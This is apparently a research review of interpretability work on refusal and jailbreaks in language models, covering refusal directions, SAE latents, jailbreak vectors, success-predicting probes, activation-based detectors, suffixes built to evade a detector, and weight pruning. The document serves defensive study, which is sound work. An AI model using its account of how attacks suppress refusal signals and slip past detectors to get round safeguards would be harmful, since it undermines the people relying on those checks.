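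Two perpendicular directions share no component, but both can cause refusal if later layers respond to each of them. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing along the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction may work by making the model treat the request as harmful, which then leads it to refuse.

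Removing a direction is a different test from adding one. In the example, when the direction for treating the model as a person is removed from a crime request, the first number falls only from 0.91 to 0.73, so the model might still refuse. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of refusals, and usually far fewer.

Joad and colleagues report that a direction from a mixture of refusal types was much more effective, stopping 81% of refusals in Gemma, and interpret this as evidence of a shared component. In their detailed results, however, the 81% comes from the best run of a different method of selecting prompts, and the mixture averaged 46%. A direction from prompts selected within a single collection reached 76%, while their standard direction from the same collection reached only 2%. The choice of individual prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much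 as mixing refusal types.

### Shared latents and their limits

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared component more directly. For each type of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 SAE latents at a given layer by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They kept the top 1,000 from each ranking and counted how many latents were in all 11 lists:

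| Layer | Latents in all 11 lists | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 878 | 88% |
| 20 | 893 | 89% |
| 31 | 882 | 88% |

They conclude that the model has a common core of refusal latents, along with specialized ones for particular subjects and styles, such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio. Different refusal directions could then be different mixtures of mostly the same latents.

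The steering results support this to some extent. Steering along the average direction of ten latents for each refusal type raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects. Ten latents per type are therefore enough to reproduce the main behavior.

The overlap of almost 90% is harder to interpret, because lists of top latents can overlap heavily even when the directions are nearly orthogonal. At layer 20, incomplete requests and the prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, share 849 of their top 1,000 latents, but the cosine between their directions is −0.06. The lists show which latents tend to be more active, but not how much each one contributes.

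Ties could also have inflated the count. Most SAE latents are inactive on any given token, so fewer than 1,000 may have been more active on refused prompts. Latents with a difference of zero would then fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear in every list. Comparing only the ten latents used for steering would be a stricter test of the common core.

The meaning of a shared latent is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues used GPT-4 to label latents from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 linked one latent to missing attachments when given prompts of all types, but to malware and publishing people's private information when given only prompts about crime. The latent may respond to something these prompts have in common, or the labels may mainly describe the particular prompts GPT-4 was given.

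Another SAE might also divide the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired up the latents from two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the vectors that detect the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the vectors that rebuild the activation did too. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

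The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to Joad and colleagues' results. The Gemma SAEs they used are smaller and of a different kind, and Paulo and Belrose found that stability depends on both size and design. Some earlier studies of small SAEs found that more than 90% of latents were shared. But the Google DeepMind team that made the Gemma SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same random seed, so the similar counts at three layers are less independent than they look. Repeating the analysis with SAEs from other seeds would show whether the common core depends on the seed.

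### Over-refusal directions that depend on the task

Refusals of harmless requests seem to vary more than refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and answering questions about supplied text. A model may refuse to translate a sentence about killing someone, for example, even though translating it is harmless.

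The activations of these requests grouped mainly by task. Refused translation requests lay close to answered ones, and the small shift between them had a different direction from the shift in other tasks. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the harmful-refusal direction therefore reduced over-refusal, but it reduced correct refusals more. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more correct refusals.

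Maskey and colleagues conclude that one direction works for refusing harmful requests regardless of the task, but that over-refusal needs several. The comparison is uneven, because the harmful requests were mostly direct instructions or requests to rephrase something, while the over-refusals came from four different tasks. This wider range of prompts probably explains some of the greater variety in over-refusal.

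Joad and colleagues found similar results with different prompts. They computed an over-refusal direction by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refused harmful requests. Over-refusal directions from two separate collections had a cosine similarity of 0.15 with each other, although one came from only 23 refused prompts.

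A cosine of 0.41 is still enough to cause false alarms. If a harmless request shifts the activations partly along the refusal direction, a detector that uses this direction will give the request a higher score. This may be one reason Yin and colleagues' detector raises so many false alarms.

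## Whether different jailbreak techniques share an internal mechanism

Jailbreaks work by getting past refusal, so anyone building a detector that reads a refusal signal needs to know whether different techniques weaken that signal in the same way. The cleanest test is to apply many attack types to the same harmful requests, so that differences in the activations come from the attack and not from the harm. The results of such studies seem to conflict. A correction derived from one attack type usually works on others, but a probe that predicts which attempts will succeed often fails on attack types it wasn't trained on.

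### A vector for each jailbreak type

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, made the early case for a shared mechanism. They combined 25 attack types with 352 harmful requests on four chat models that are now old: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each attack type that worked well enough, they read the residual stream at the end of the instruction in a middle layer and computed a jailbreak vector:

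v_j = average of (activation with attack j − activation of the same request without it)

Both versions contain the same request, so most of what is specific to its topic should cancel out. The vectors for different attack types had cosine similarities mainly between 0.4 and 0.6. The vectors for attacks that imitate an encyclopedia article were somewhat less similar to the rest.

A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because all the vectors start from the same point, the average plain request. If the plain requests, jailbreak type A and jailbreak type B were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the plain requests to A and to B would then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two jailbreak types would therefore get this value even if they were no more like each other than either is like a plain request. The similarity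 would come from both moving away from the requests the model refuses.

### How far a correction carries over

The steering test is more informative. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the activations while the model answered. Every jailbreak had succeeded before steering, so the starting rate is 100%. The table shows the share that still succeeded, averaged over attack types:

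| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective jailbreak vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Least effective jailbreak vector | 13% | 14% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Translation into Italian | 36% | 15% | 4% | not reported |
| Random vector of equal length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Even the least effective jailbreak vector stopped most attacks of other types. These included optimized suffixes, which look like gibberish and don't obviously resemble a persona or a writing task. Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a component.

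The Italian row, which comes from their detailed results, complicates that conclusion. Translation rarely worked as a jailbreak, succeeding on only 0.9% of requests in Qwen and 3.7% in Vicuna 13B. Yet subtracting its vector stopped 96% of the successful jailbreaks in Qwen and 64% in Vicuna 13B. A likely reason is that subtracting any of these vectors adds back the average plain request, which the model refuses. Part of the transfer would then come from the plain requests rather than from anything the attacks share. The genuine jailbreak vectors still did better than the Italian one on average, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

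Ball and colleagues also asked whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful attacks reduced the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, but attacks that reduced it more weren't consistently more successful. Poetry tasks caused one of the largest reductions but were among the less successful attacks on Vicuna 13B, at 33%. One persona attack barely reduced the similarity in Qwen but succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers measured their direction at the end-of-instruction marker, where Zhao and colleagues later found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. When Ball's team averaged over all the tokens instead, the reductions were smaller in three of the four models.

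### Weaker refusal, to different degrees

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the components behind such changes by testing seven attack strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. For each attention head and MLP, they calculated how much its output favored a refusal word such as "cannot" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". The jailbreaks weakened the components that favor refusal and strengthened those that favor agreement. This is consistent with the suppressed attention heads that Yin and colleagues later found.

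In the later layers of Llama-2-7B, a probe for harmful content classified rule-based and demonstration-based attacks as safe, but evolutionary and multi-agent attacks as harmful. Such a probe could therefore catch some attack families and miss others, although all of them weaken refusal.

He and colleagues also report that nearly all the strategies deceive the model in roughly its first ten layers. This claim is less convincing because their probes became reliable only around the tenth layer, even on plain prompts. The strong correlation they found between the probe's output and the behavior of the key components is also partly built into their method, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the components.

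### Predicting which attempts succeed

The main evidence against a single mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They tested five open models on 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and with 35 attack methods applied, for a total of 10,800 prompts per model. An automatic grader decided whether each answer was harmful.

Most attempts failed. The median method succeeded 2 to 10% of the time in four of the models and 26% in Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. The most successful method also varied by model; for example, it was an encyclopedia format in Gemma and a persona in Ministral.

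The researchers then trained probes to predict success from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One kind was linear. The other two were small neural networks, an MLP and a transformer, which can learn non-linear patterns. The training and test data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would give 50%. To test transfer, the researchers retrained the probes with one of the most successful attack methods left out and tested them on that method. These are the accuracies for the linear and MLP probes:

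| Model | Linear, known methods | Linear, held-out methods | MLP, known methods | MLP, held-out methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

The transformer probes also scored lower on held-out jailbreak methods (48 to 76%) than on known ones (70 to 88%). Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on distinct internal features and that no single universal direction explains their success. They add that universal features may still exist in a form their probes can't capture.

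Accuracy varied widely around the averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe was more than 80% accurate on 4 of the 11 held-out sets, but in Qwen it did not exceed 80% on any of them. The paper numbers the held-out methods without naming them, so readers can't tell whether a probe transfers better between related methods, such as two personas, than between a persona and an optimized suffix.

### Two other explanations for the weak transfer

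A probe can do well on known jailbreak methods just by recognizing them. Suppose one method succeeds in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%. A probe that identifies the method, and predicts success for the first and failure for the second, is right 90% of the time without learning anything about why a particular attempt works. It can't do this for a method it wasn't trained on. The real success rates ranged from over 90% for one persona in Ministral to almost nothing for some encoded requests, so the probes could have used this strategy. They could therefore do well on known methods and poorly on new ones even if every jailbreak worked in the same way. Comparing them with a predictor given only the method's name would show how much of their accuracy comes from recognizing the method, but Kirch and colleagues don't report this comparison.

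Measuring transfer by accuracy may also make it look worse than it is. Nearly every held-out set contains all 300 attempts with its method, so the sets were apparently not balanced between success and failure. In Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful jailbreak method worked only about 14% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time, so a probe with 55 to 64% accuracy must have predicted success far too often.

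That could be a problem with the threshold. Suppose 30 of 300 attempts succeed, and a probe scores every success higher than every failure but puts all 300 attempts above its threshold for success. Its accuracy would be 10%, even though its AUROC would be a perfect 1. Reporting AUROC for each held-out method would show whether the probe's signal transfers even when its threshold doesn't.

Given these explanations, the weak transfer is better evidence about these probes than about the number of mechanisms inside the model, though the explanations don't show that a universal signal exists.

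The case for non-linear features has a similar weakness. Linear probes predicted jailbreak success about as well as non-linear ones, so the evidence for non-linear features comes from steering. On 100 plain harmful requests, the five models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Steering with the MLP probe reduced this to 4.8%, compared with 15.2% for the linear probe. But the two steering methods differ in more than the probe. Linear steering adds the same vector every time, while MLP steering adjusts each activation repeatedly until the probe's output changes. MLP steering also did better only when the probes used activations averaged over all layers. With probes trained on a single middle layer, linear steering reduced compliance to 13.2%, compared with 16.2% for MLP steering.

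### Correcting, predicting and detecting

Both sets of results can be right, because Ball and colleagues tested whether a correction transfers between jailbreak techniques, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether a prediction of success does. A filter that screens prompts has a third task, recognizing an attempt whether or not it would work.

| Task | What the method has to tell apart or change | Who tested it |
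|---|---|---|
| Correcting behavior | turn a harmful answer into a refusal | Ball and colleagues |
| Predicting success | jailbreaks that work and jailbreaks that fail | Kirch and colleagues |
| Detecting an attempt | jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Kadali and Papalexakis (below) |

An invented example shows how a correction can transfer between jailbreak techniques when a prediction doesn't. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 9. Personas and optimized suffixes both lower the signal by 3 to 6, depending on the request, but they do so through entirely different features. Adding 3 to the signal restores refusal under either attack, because the lowest possible value is then 9 − 6 + 3 = 6. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is harder, because it requires estimating whether the reduction is at least 4. A probe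 trained on personas may base that estimate on features that suffixes lack, and so fail on suffixes.

In this example, a probe that read the refusal signal would predict success for both attacks. But training may not produce such a probe if features of the individual attacks predict the labels just as well.

The steering results from Kirch and colleagues fit this account. Probes that often failed to predict whether new jailbreak methods would succeed could still steer models to refuse plain harmful requests. This isn't a strict test of transfer, because the training data included some plain requests.

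Detecting an attempt can be easier than either of the other tasks, because a detector can use any difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared the two in eight models. They stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array and reduced it to a few patterns. A simple classifier on those patterns separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts layer by layer. The eight models include base models with no safety training and a Llama model whose refusal training had been removed, so the separation in those models probably doesn't depend on refusal.

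Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer that separates the two groups well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. The separation may just reflect the length and style of jailbreak prompts. When they skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in the Llama model without refusal training, they blocked 78% of jailbreaks, and the model behaved normally on 94% of harmless prompts.

### Features that go quiet under attack

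A jailbreak could work by adding something to the model's internal state or by removing something from it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for removal in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They compared SAE latents on the words of a harmful request with the latents on the same words inside a jailbreak. This keeps the harm constant, and the attack's own wording affects the comparison only by changing how the model processes the request.

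Assogba and colleagues ranked the latents by how consistently they changed, whether up or down. In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 became weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 of them didn't activate there at all. They suggest that jailbreaks often suppress features of the original request instead of introducing new ones.

It is less clear what those features represent. The top latent responds to legal restrictions on speech and assembly, which is plausibly connected to refusal, but others respond to musicians, health drinks or Java code. The highest-ranked latents also have almost the same average activation on the plain requests, about 11, which would be odd for 25 separate concepts related to harm. They may instead be responding to the request's position, since a plain request comes near the start of the prompt, while the same words inside a jailbreak usually come after other text. Placing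 harmful requests inside neutral text of the same length would test this, but the comparison doesn't include such prompts.

Restoring the suppressed latents changes the model's behavior, and the effect transfers to other kinds of attack. The researchers chose the latents using five attacks that put a template around the request. Steering with those latents also reduced harmful answers to attacks that rewrite the request completely, including an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt. Effective steering often took tens or hundreds of latents.

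The transfer comes with a loss of usefulness that Ball and colleagues' figures don't show. The next table gives safety scores under the adaptive attack, with 1 meaning no harmful answers. The limit is the largest drop the researchers allowed on any of three usefulness tests (knowledge, instruction following and fluency), each scored from 0 to 1. The dense vector is the average difference in ordinary activations, much like a jailbreak vector.

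| Model and method | No steering | Drop of at most 0.10 | Drop of at most 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE latents | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense vector | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE latents | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B, dense vector | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With these limits, the dense vector has almost no effect. Ball and colleagues noticed occasional repetition in the steered answers but set no such limits, so the near-total transfer they found may depend partly on strong steering.

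Instruction following declined most. In all four models that Assogba and colleagues tested, it generally fell further as safety improved. Exploiting the model's general tendency to follow instructions may therefore be part of what jailbreaks share. If so, it would be hard to correct them all without making the model less likely to follow ordinary instructions.

### A refusal signal that begins before the attack

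Some attacks add their text after the harmful request. This text can't change what the model computed over the request, because attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this fact in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*.

Hu and colleagues first looked for where refusal begins. They used activation patching to copy activations from a harmful request into a matching harmless one, then checked whether the model refused the harmless request. Over 40 pairs, the strongest effect outside the harmful word itself came from the tokens right after it, in the intermediate layers. At later tokens, the effect was weaker and appeared in deeper layers. In a larger test with 160 pairs on Llama-3.2-3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused refusal more than 60% of the time at best, compared with about 30% for the last token. They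 call this pattern a refusal trajectory. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a similar fading of the harm signal in role-plays.

The detector scans a block of middle layers and all the tokens for such patterns, and keeps the strongest response of each filter wherever it occurs. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing those labeled as jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which often sound harmful. The figures below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order:

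| Attack family | Caught by trajectory detector | Caught by linear probe | Resisted by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 99 / 99 / 98 | 99 / 99 / 93 | 98 / 65 / 97 |
| Prefilling | 99 / 99 / 99 | 97 / 68 / 87 | 25 / 15 / 40 |
| Optimized suffix | 88 / 97 / 85 | 83 / 71 / 64 | 71 / 45 / 88 |
| Evolutionary | 99 / 99 / 100 | 99 / 32 / 99 | 56 / 3 / 54 |

The trajectory detector is much more consistent than the linear probe, especially on Mistral. This is good evidence that a readout can transfer to attack families it was not trained on, at least for these three.

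The argument that later text cannot change earlier activations applies most directly to optimized suffixes, yet these are the hardest attacks for the detector. A suffix leaves the activations over the request unchanged, but it can still change the final score because the detector also uses activations over the suffix, and strong ones there can count as evidence that the prompt is harmless. Evolutionary attacks can put text before the request, so the argument does not guarantee that they will be detected, and the high detection rates for them are purely an experimental result.

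Reading only the last token gave much worse results. In Qwen, a fixed direction at that position detected 50% of plain harmful requests and none of those with an optimized suffix, which suggests that the suffix suppressed the signal there. In Llama, it detected less than 1% of the suffix attacks but also only 13% of the plain requests, so the threshold accounts for much of that failure.

A detector that averaged the same kind of direction over all tokens flagged every attack of all three families in both models, but it flagged fewer than a third of the plain harmful requests and was at chance on XSTest. It apparently responded to the form of the attacks rather than to harm, although its training data contained no labeled jailbreaks. The trajectory detector may do the same to some extent. XSTest doesn't put harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the 10% false-alarm rate is weak evidence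 about ordinary role-plays.

Hu and colleagues also attacked their own detector with suffixes designed to evade it, using 70 requests on Qwen. The detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. The share of harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%, because many of the new suffixes made the request unintelligible to the model. The search for suffixes was short and prioritized evasion over harmful answers, so a more patient attacker might do better.

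Encoded requests are a more basic limit on this check. The trajectory starts when the model recognizes something harmful, and Hu and colleagues warn that it may never start if the model can't decode the text. They recommend decoding such inputs before the check. If the model can't read the encoding, a missed detection may not matter much, because the model can't follow the request either. Kirch and colleagues found that fully encoded requests were among the least successful attacks on all five models in their experiments. The risk is greater when a model decodes the request well enough to answer it but doesn't connect the decoded meaning with refusal.

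## Whether harmful output of different kinds depends on the same weights

An attack that evades a detector does harm only if the model then writes a harmful answer. The studies described so far looked for a shared pattern in activations, which differ from one text to the next. A shared mechanism could also lie in the weights, the fixed numbers that a model multiplies its activations by. If a model uses the same weights to write hate speech, malware and instructions for violence, removing the weights behind one should also weaken its ability to write the others.

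In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of harmful output depend on the same weights, using Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The kinds they tested seem to share weights. But models with those weights removed can still recognize harmful requests, so the result is much better evidence about what models write than about what a detector can read from a prompt.

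### Scoring and removing weights

The method, called pruning, sets selected weights to zero. To choose them, Orgad and colleagues collected 412 harmful requests, along with answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. They then scored each weight W by its estimated contribution to those answers:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the harmful answer, so a high loss means an unlikely answer. ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W increases. Setting the weight to zero changes W by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed.

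Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores help produce harmful answers, and those with positive scores make them less likely. The estimate treats every weight separately, so the researchers still had to measure the effect of removing thousands at once.

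Some of these weights also matter for ordinary answers, so the researchers scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions from Alpaca, ignoring the sign, and did not prune those that mattered most. For example, if the harmful ranking selects weights A, B, C and D, and the harmless ranking includes B and D, they prune only A and C.

About 0.0005% of all parameters remained, or roughly 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion. They come from both the attention and MLP matrices. In a talk about the project, Orgad (2026) said there are usually 100 or fewer in each matrix, which may hold 16 million parameters.

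### How much harmful output pruning removes

The main tests used requests from a separate collection, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its answer was, so garbled text scores low. Unpruned models refuse most such requests when asked plainly, so the researchers also used several kinds of attack. The table shows how much pruning reduced the average score:

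| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Translation plus a jailbreak instruction | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Encoded request | not tested | 88% | 76% |
| 256 harmful examples in the prompt | 44% | 93% | 95% |
| Further training on harmless data | 88% | 59% | 32% |

The same small set of weights therefore matters in quite different types of attack. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that a correction derived from one jailbreak technique usually works against others.

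However, the pruned models kept some of the ability. In the hardest test, the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of the answer, a technique called prefilling. Pruning then lowered Llama's average score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen 32B still scored 0.46.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing random weights of similar size, in equal numbers from each matrix, had almost no effect on either harmful answers or general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights while keeping the top ones reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top ones did, and in Llama it damaged instruction following more. The gradual decline suggests that the selected weights are the most important part of a larger set that has no sharp boundary.

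The weights behind harmful answers are compact in number but spread over many layers. For refusal, pruning within five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning the whole model. For harmful answers, pruning within any quarter of Llama's layers fell far short of the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half the layers weren't enough.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights using examples from one category and tested the model on another. Some requests belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. The researchers removed these from the pruning data and checked the test requests by hand. This left too few examples for some pairs of categories, so the matrix of results has gaps.

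In every testable pair of categories, pruning for one substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. In Llama, for example, pruning for malware also reduced adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The effect was strongest in Qwen 14B, but Orgad said in the talk that this model produced gibberish when given harmful requests, while Qwen 32B stayed more coherent and so received higher scores. The difference between the two models may therefore reflect how badly their answers broke down rather than how much the harms depend on the same weights.

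The weights selected for different harm categories also overlapped consistently, but they had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

Trivia is a weak comparison because its answers are short facts, while harmful answers are often long instructions or stories. Sparing the weights that matter for Alpaca should remove part of this difference. A stricter control would use long harmless instructions written by the same model, on subjects that differ from each other as much as malware and hate speech do.

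Refusal could also explain some of the transfer. Pruning often made models refuse more, and across models, larger reductions in harmful answers went with larger increases in refusal (a correlation of 0.66). Pruning still had an effect after the researchers disabled refusal, so refusal can't be the whole explanation. But according to Orgad, they couldn't remove refusal entirely without breaking the model, so the remaining refusal may have contributed.

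A further experiment suggests that harmful output has more than one shared mechanism. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this with bad advice about medicine, extreme sports and finance. Pruning the weights behind one kind of bad advice before the training usually limited the spread to unrelated questions, even when the training used another kind. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. Pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests only occasionally limited the spread. A model may therefore use largely different weights to comply with harmful requests than to give harmful advice that nobody asked for.

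### The cost to harmless answers

General ability declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen 14B, and average scores on a set of reasoning tests fell by four or five points.

The side effects were much larger on harmless requests close to subjects that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusals of harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14B model added an apology 73% of the time and the 32B model 46% of the time, which neither had done before. So the weights also affect harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, which makes them less specific to harm than the general tests suggest.

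Pruning separates some abilities less cleanly. Removing the weights behind factual answers reduced both trivia accuracy and harmful output. Harmful output depends on general knowledge, much of which doesn't rely on the weights for harmful output.

### How the separation grows during training

Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training creates this separation between harmful and harmless abilities. They tested the idea on successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, searching for the largest reduction in harmful answers that cost at most 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy:

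| Stage of training | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First pretraining stage | 47% | not tested |
| Second pretraining stage | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

(These figures come from the best settings in a search, on requests from the collection used for pruning, so they are higher than the results on separate requests would probably be. For Olmo, 10 points is also about a quarter of its trivia accuracy.)

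After the model was fine-tuned on example answers, most of the reduction in harmful output from pruning depended on refusal. Pruning could remove most harmful output without refusal only after the model was trained on preferred answers. A Mistral model with no explicit safety training behaved like the version fine-tuned on example answers. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harmful output by 40%, compared with 92 to 97% for the Llama and Qwen chat models.

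The Olmo versions also differ in how much training they had, so safety training isn't the only possible cause. In the Qwen family, harmful and harmless abilities were already easy to separate in the pretrained models, with reductions of over 90%. These models also refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48% of cases, and Orgad suspects that their pretraining data contained safety examples. Model size matters too, because the two kinds of ability were inseparable in the smallest Qwen chat model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

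This experiment measures how well pruning separates harmful from harmless output, not how much different kinds of harmful output depend on the same weights. Recomputing the transfer matrix at each stage would show whether safety training also increases this overlap. If it does, the overlap may be limited to harms that developers train models to refuse.

### Writing harm and recognizing it

The researchers also asked the pruned models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why. These are the results for Llama and Qwen 14B, all with prefilling:

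| Measure | Llama, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models nearly stopped writing harmful answers but could still recognize most harmful requests and explain the danger. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as almost intact, but this overstates the result for Llama, which now judged about a third of harmless requests harmful. Its accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless requests, fell from about 98% to 84%. Some of that drop may have occurred because Llama became more inclined to answer "yes", not because it lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

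Prefilling was necessary because pruning also made the models often refuse to discuss harmful requests. Without prefilling, both models refused nearly every request for an explanation, and Qwen refused 91% of requests for a judgment.

For someone building a detector, this difference between writing and recognizing is the most important result. Suppose a model recognizes malware requests by one set of features and hate speech requests by another, but uses the same weights to write both kinds of answer. Pruning those weights would reduce both kinds of output, yet a probe trained on malware requests could still miss hate speech. So shared weights for writing can coexist with the category-specific harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request.

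The experiment doesn't show that recognition is separate for each harm, either. It tests recognition by asking the model whether requests are harmful, whereas an input detector reads activations, and the two methods can give different results. When the researchers pruned the weights behind Qwen's judgments, the model classified practically no harmful requests as harmful, but it still refused 81% of the harmful requests. Something in the model evidently still distinguished those requests, and a probe might have found it. Training probes for each harm on the pruned models would test this more directly.

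The shared weights are more promising for a detector that reads activations while the model writes. A weight affects the output only through the activation it multiplies. If the same weights matter for malware and hate speech but barely matter for trivia, the activations that reach them during harmful answers may have something in common. Orgad and colleagues didn't look for this common feature.

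Pruning also tests only whether weights are necessary for harmful output, not whether they are sufficient. The 40,000 weights removed from Llama can't contain everything it needs to write malware, including knowledge of grammar and a programming language. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived elsewhere. To show sufficiency, researchers would have to get harmful answers from the removed weights without the other weights that normally contribute. Even the evidence of necessity depends on the conditions, since the pruned Llama still wrote harmful answers under the hardest attacks.

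The five categories don't include spam, and all of them concern what a model writes in response to harmful requests. "Hate speech" here means text the model writes on request, while in Saghir's comparison it means a tweet the model reads. Toxicity in a user's own message is also untested, and the weights that help a model comply with harmful requests may have little to do with how it processes a message that contains no request.

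## How detectors perform on types they were not trained on

If different harms share an internal signal, a probe that has found it should also work on types missing from its training data. Many probes don't, including those that failed to predict the success of new jailbreak methods in Kirch and colleagues' experiments. Such a failure can have at least three causes:

- No common signal: the activations for the new type have nothing useful in common with those for the training types.
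- A common signal that the probe did not learn: something else, such as the wording of the training prompts, predicted the labels just as well.
- A common signal read at the wrong place: the probe reads a token, layer or component where the signal is weak.

If the types share no signal, no choice of training data will make a probe work on a type missing from that data. A developer may be able to fix the other two problems with better training data or a different readout.

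### Probes that learn the wording

*False Sense of Security* reports some of the largest drops. The researchers trained probes on the last token's activations to separate the ordinary instructions in Alpaca from one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. On unseen prompts from the same collections, accuracy was at least 98.8%. They then tested the probes on two other harmful benchmarks and on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. These are the shares of prompts that the probes flagged as malicious:

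| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

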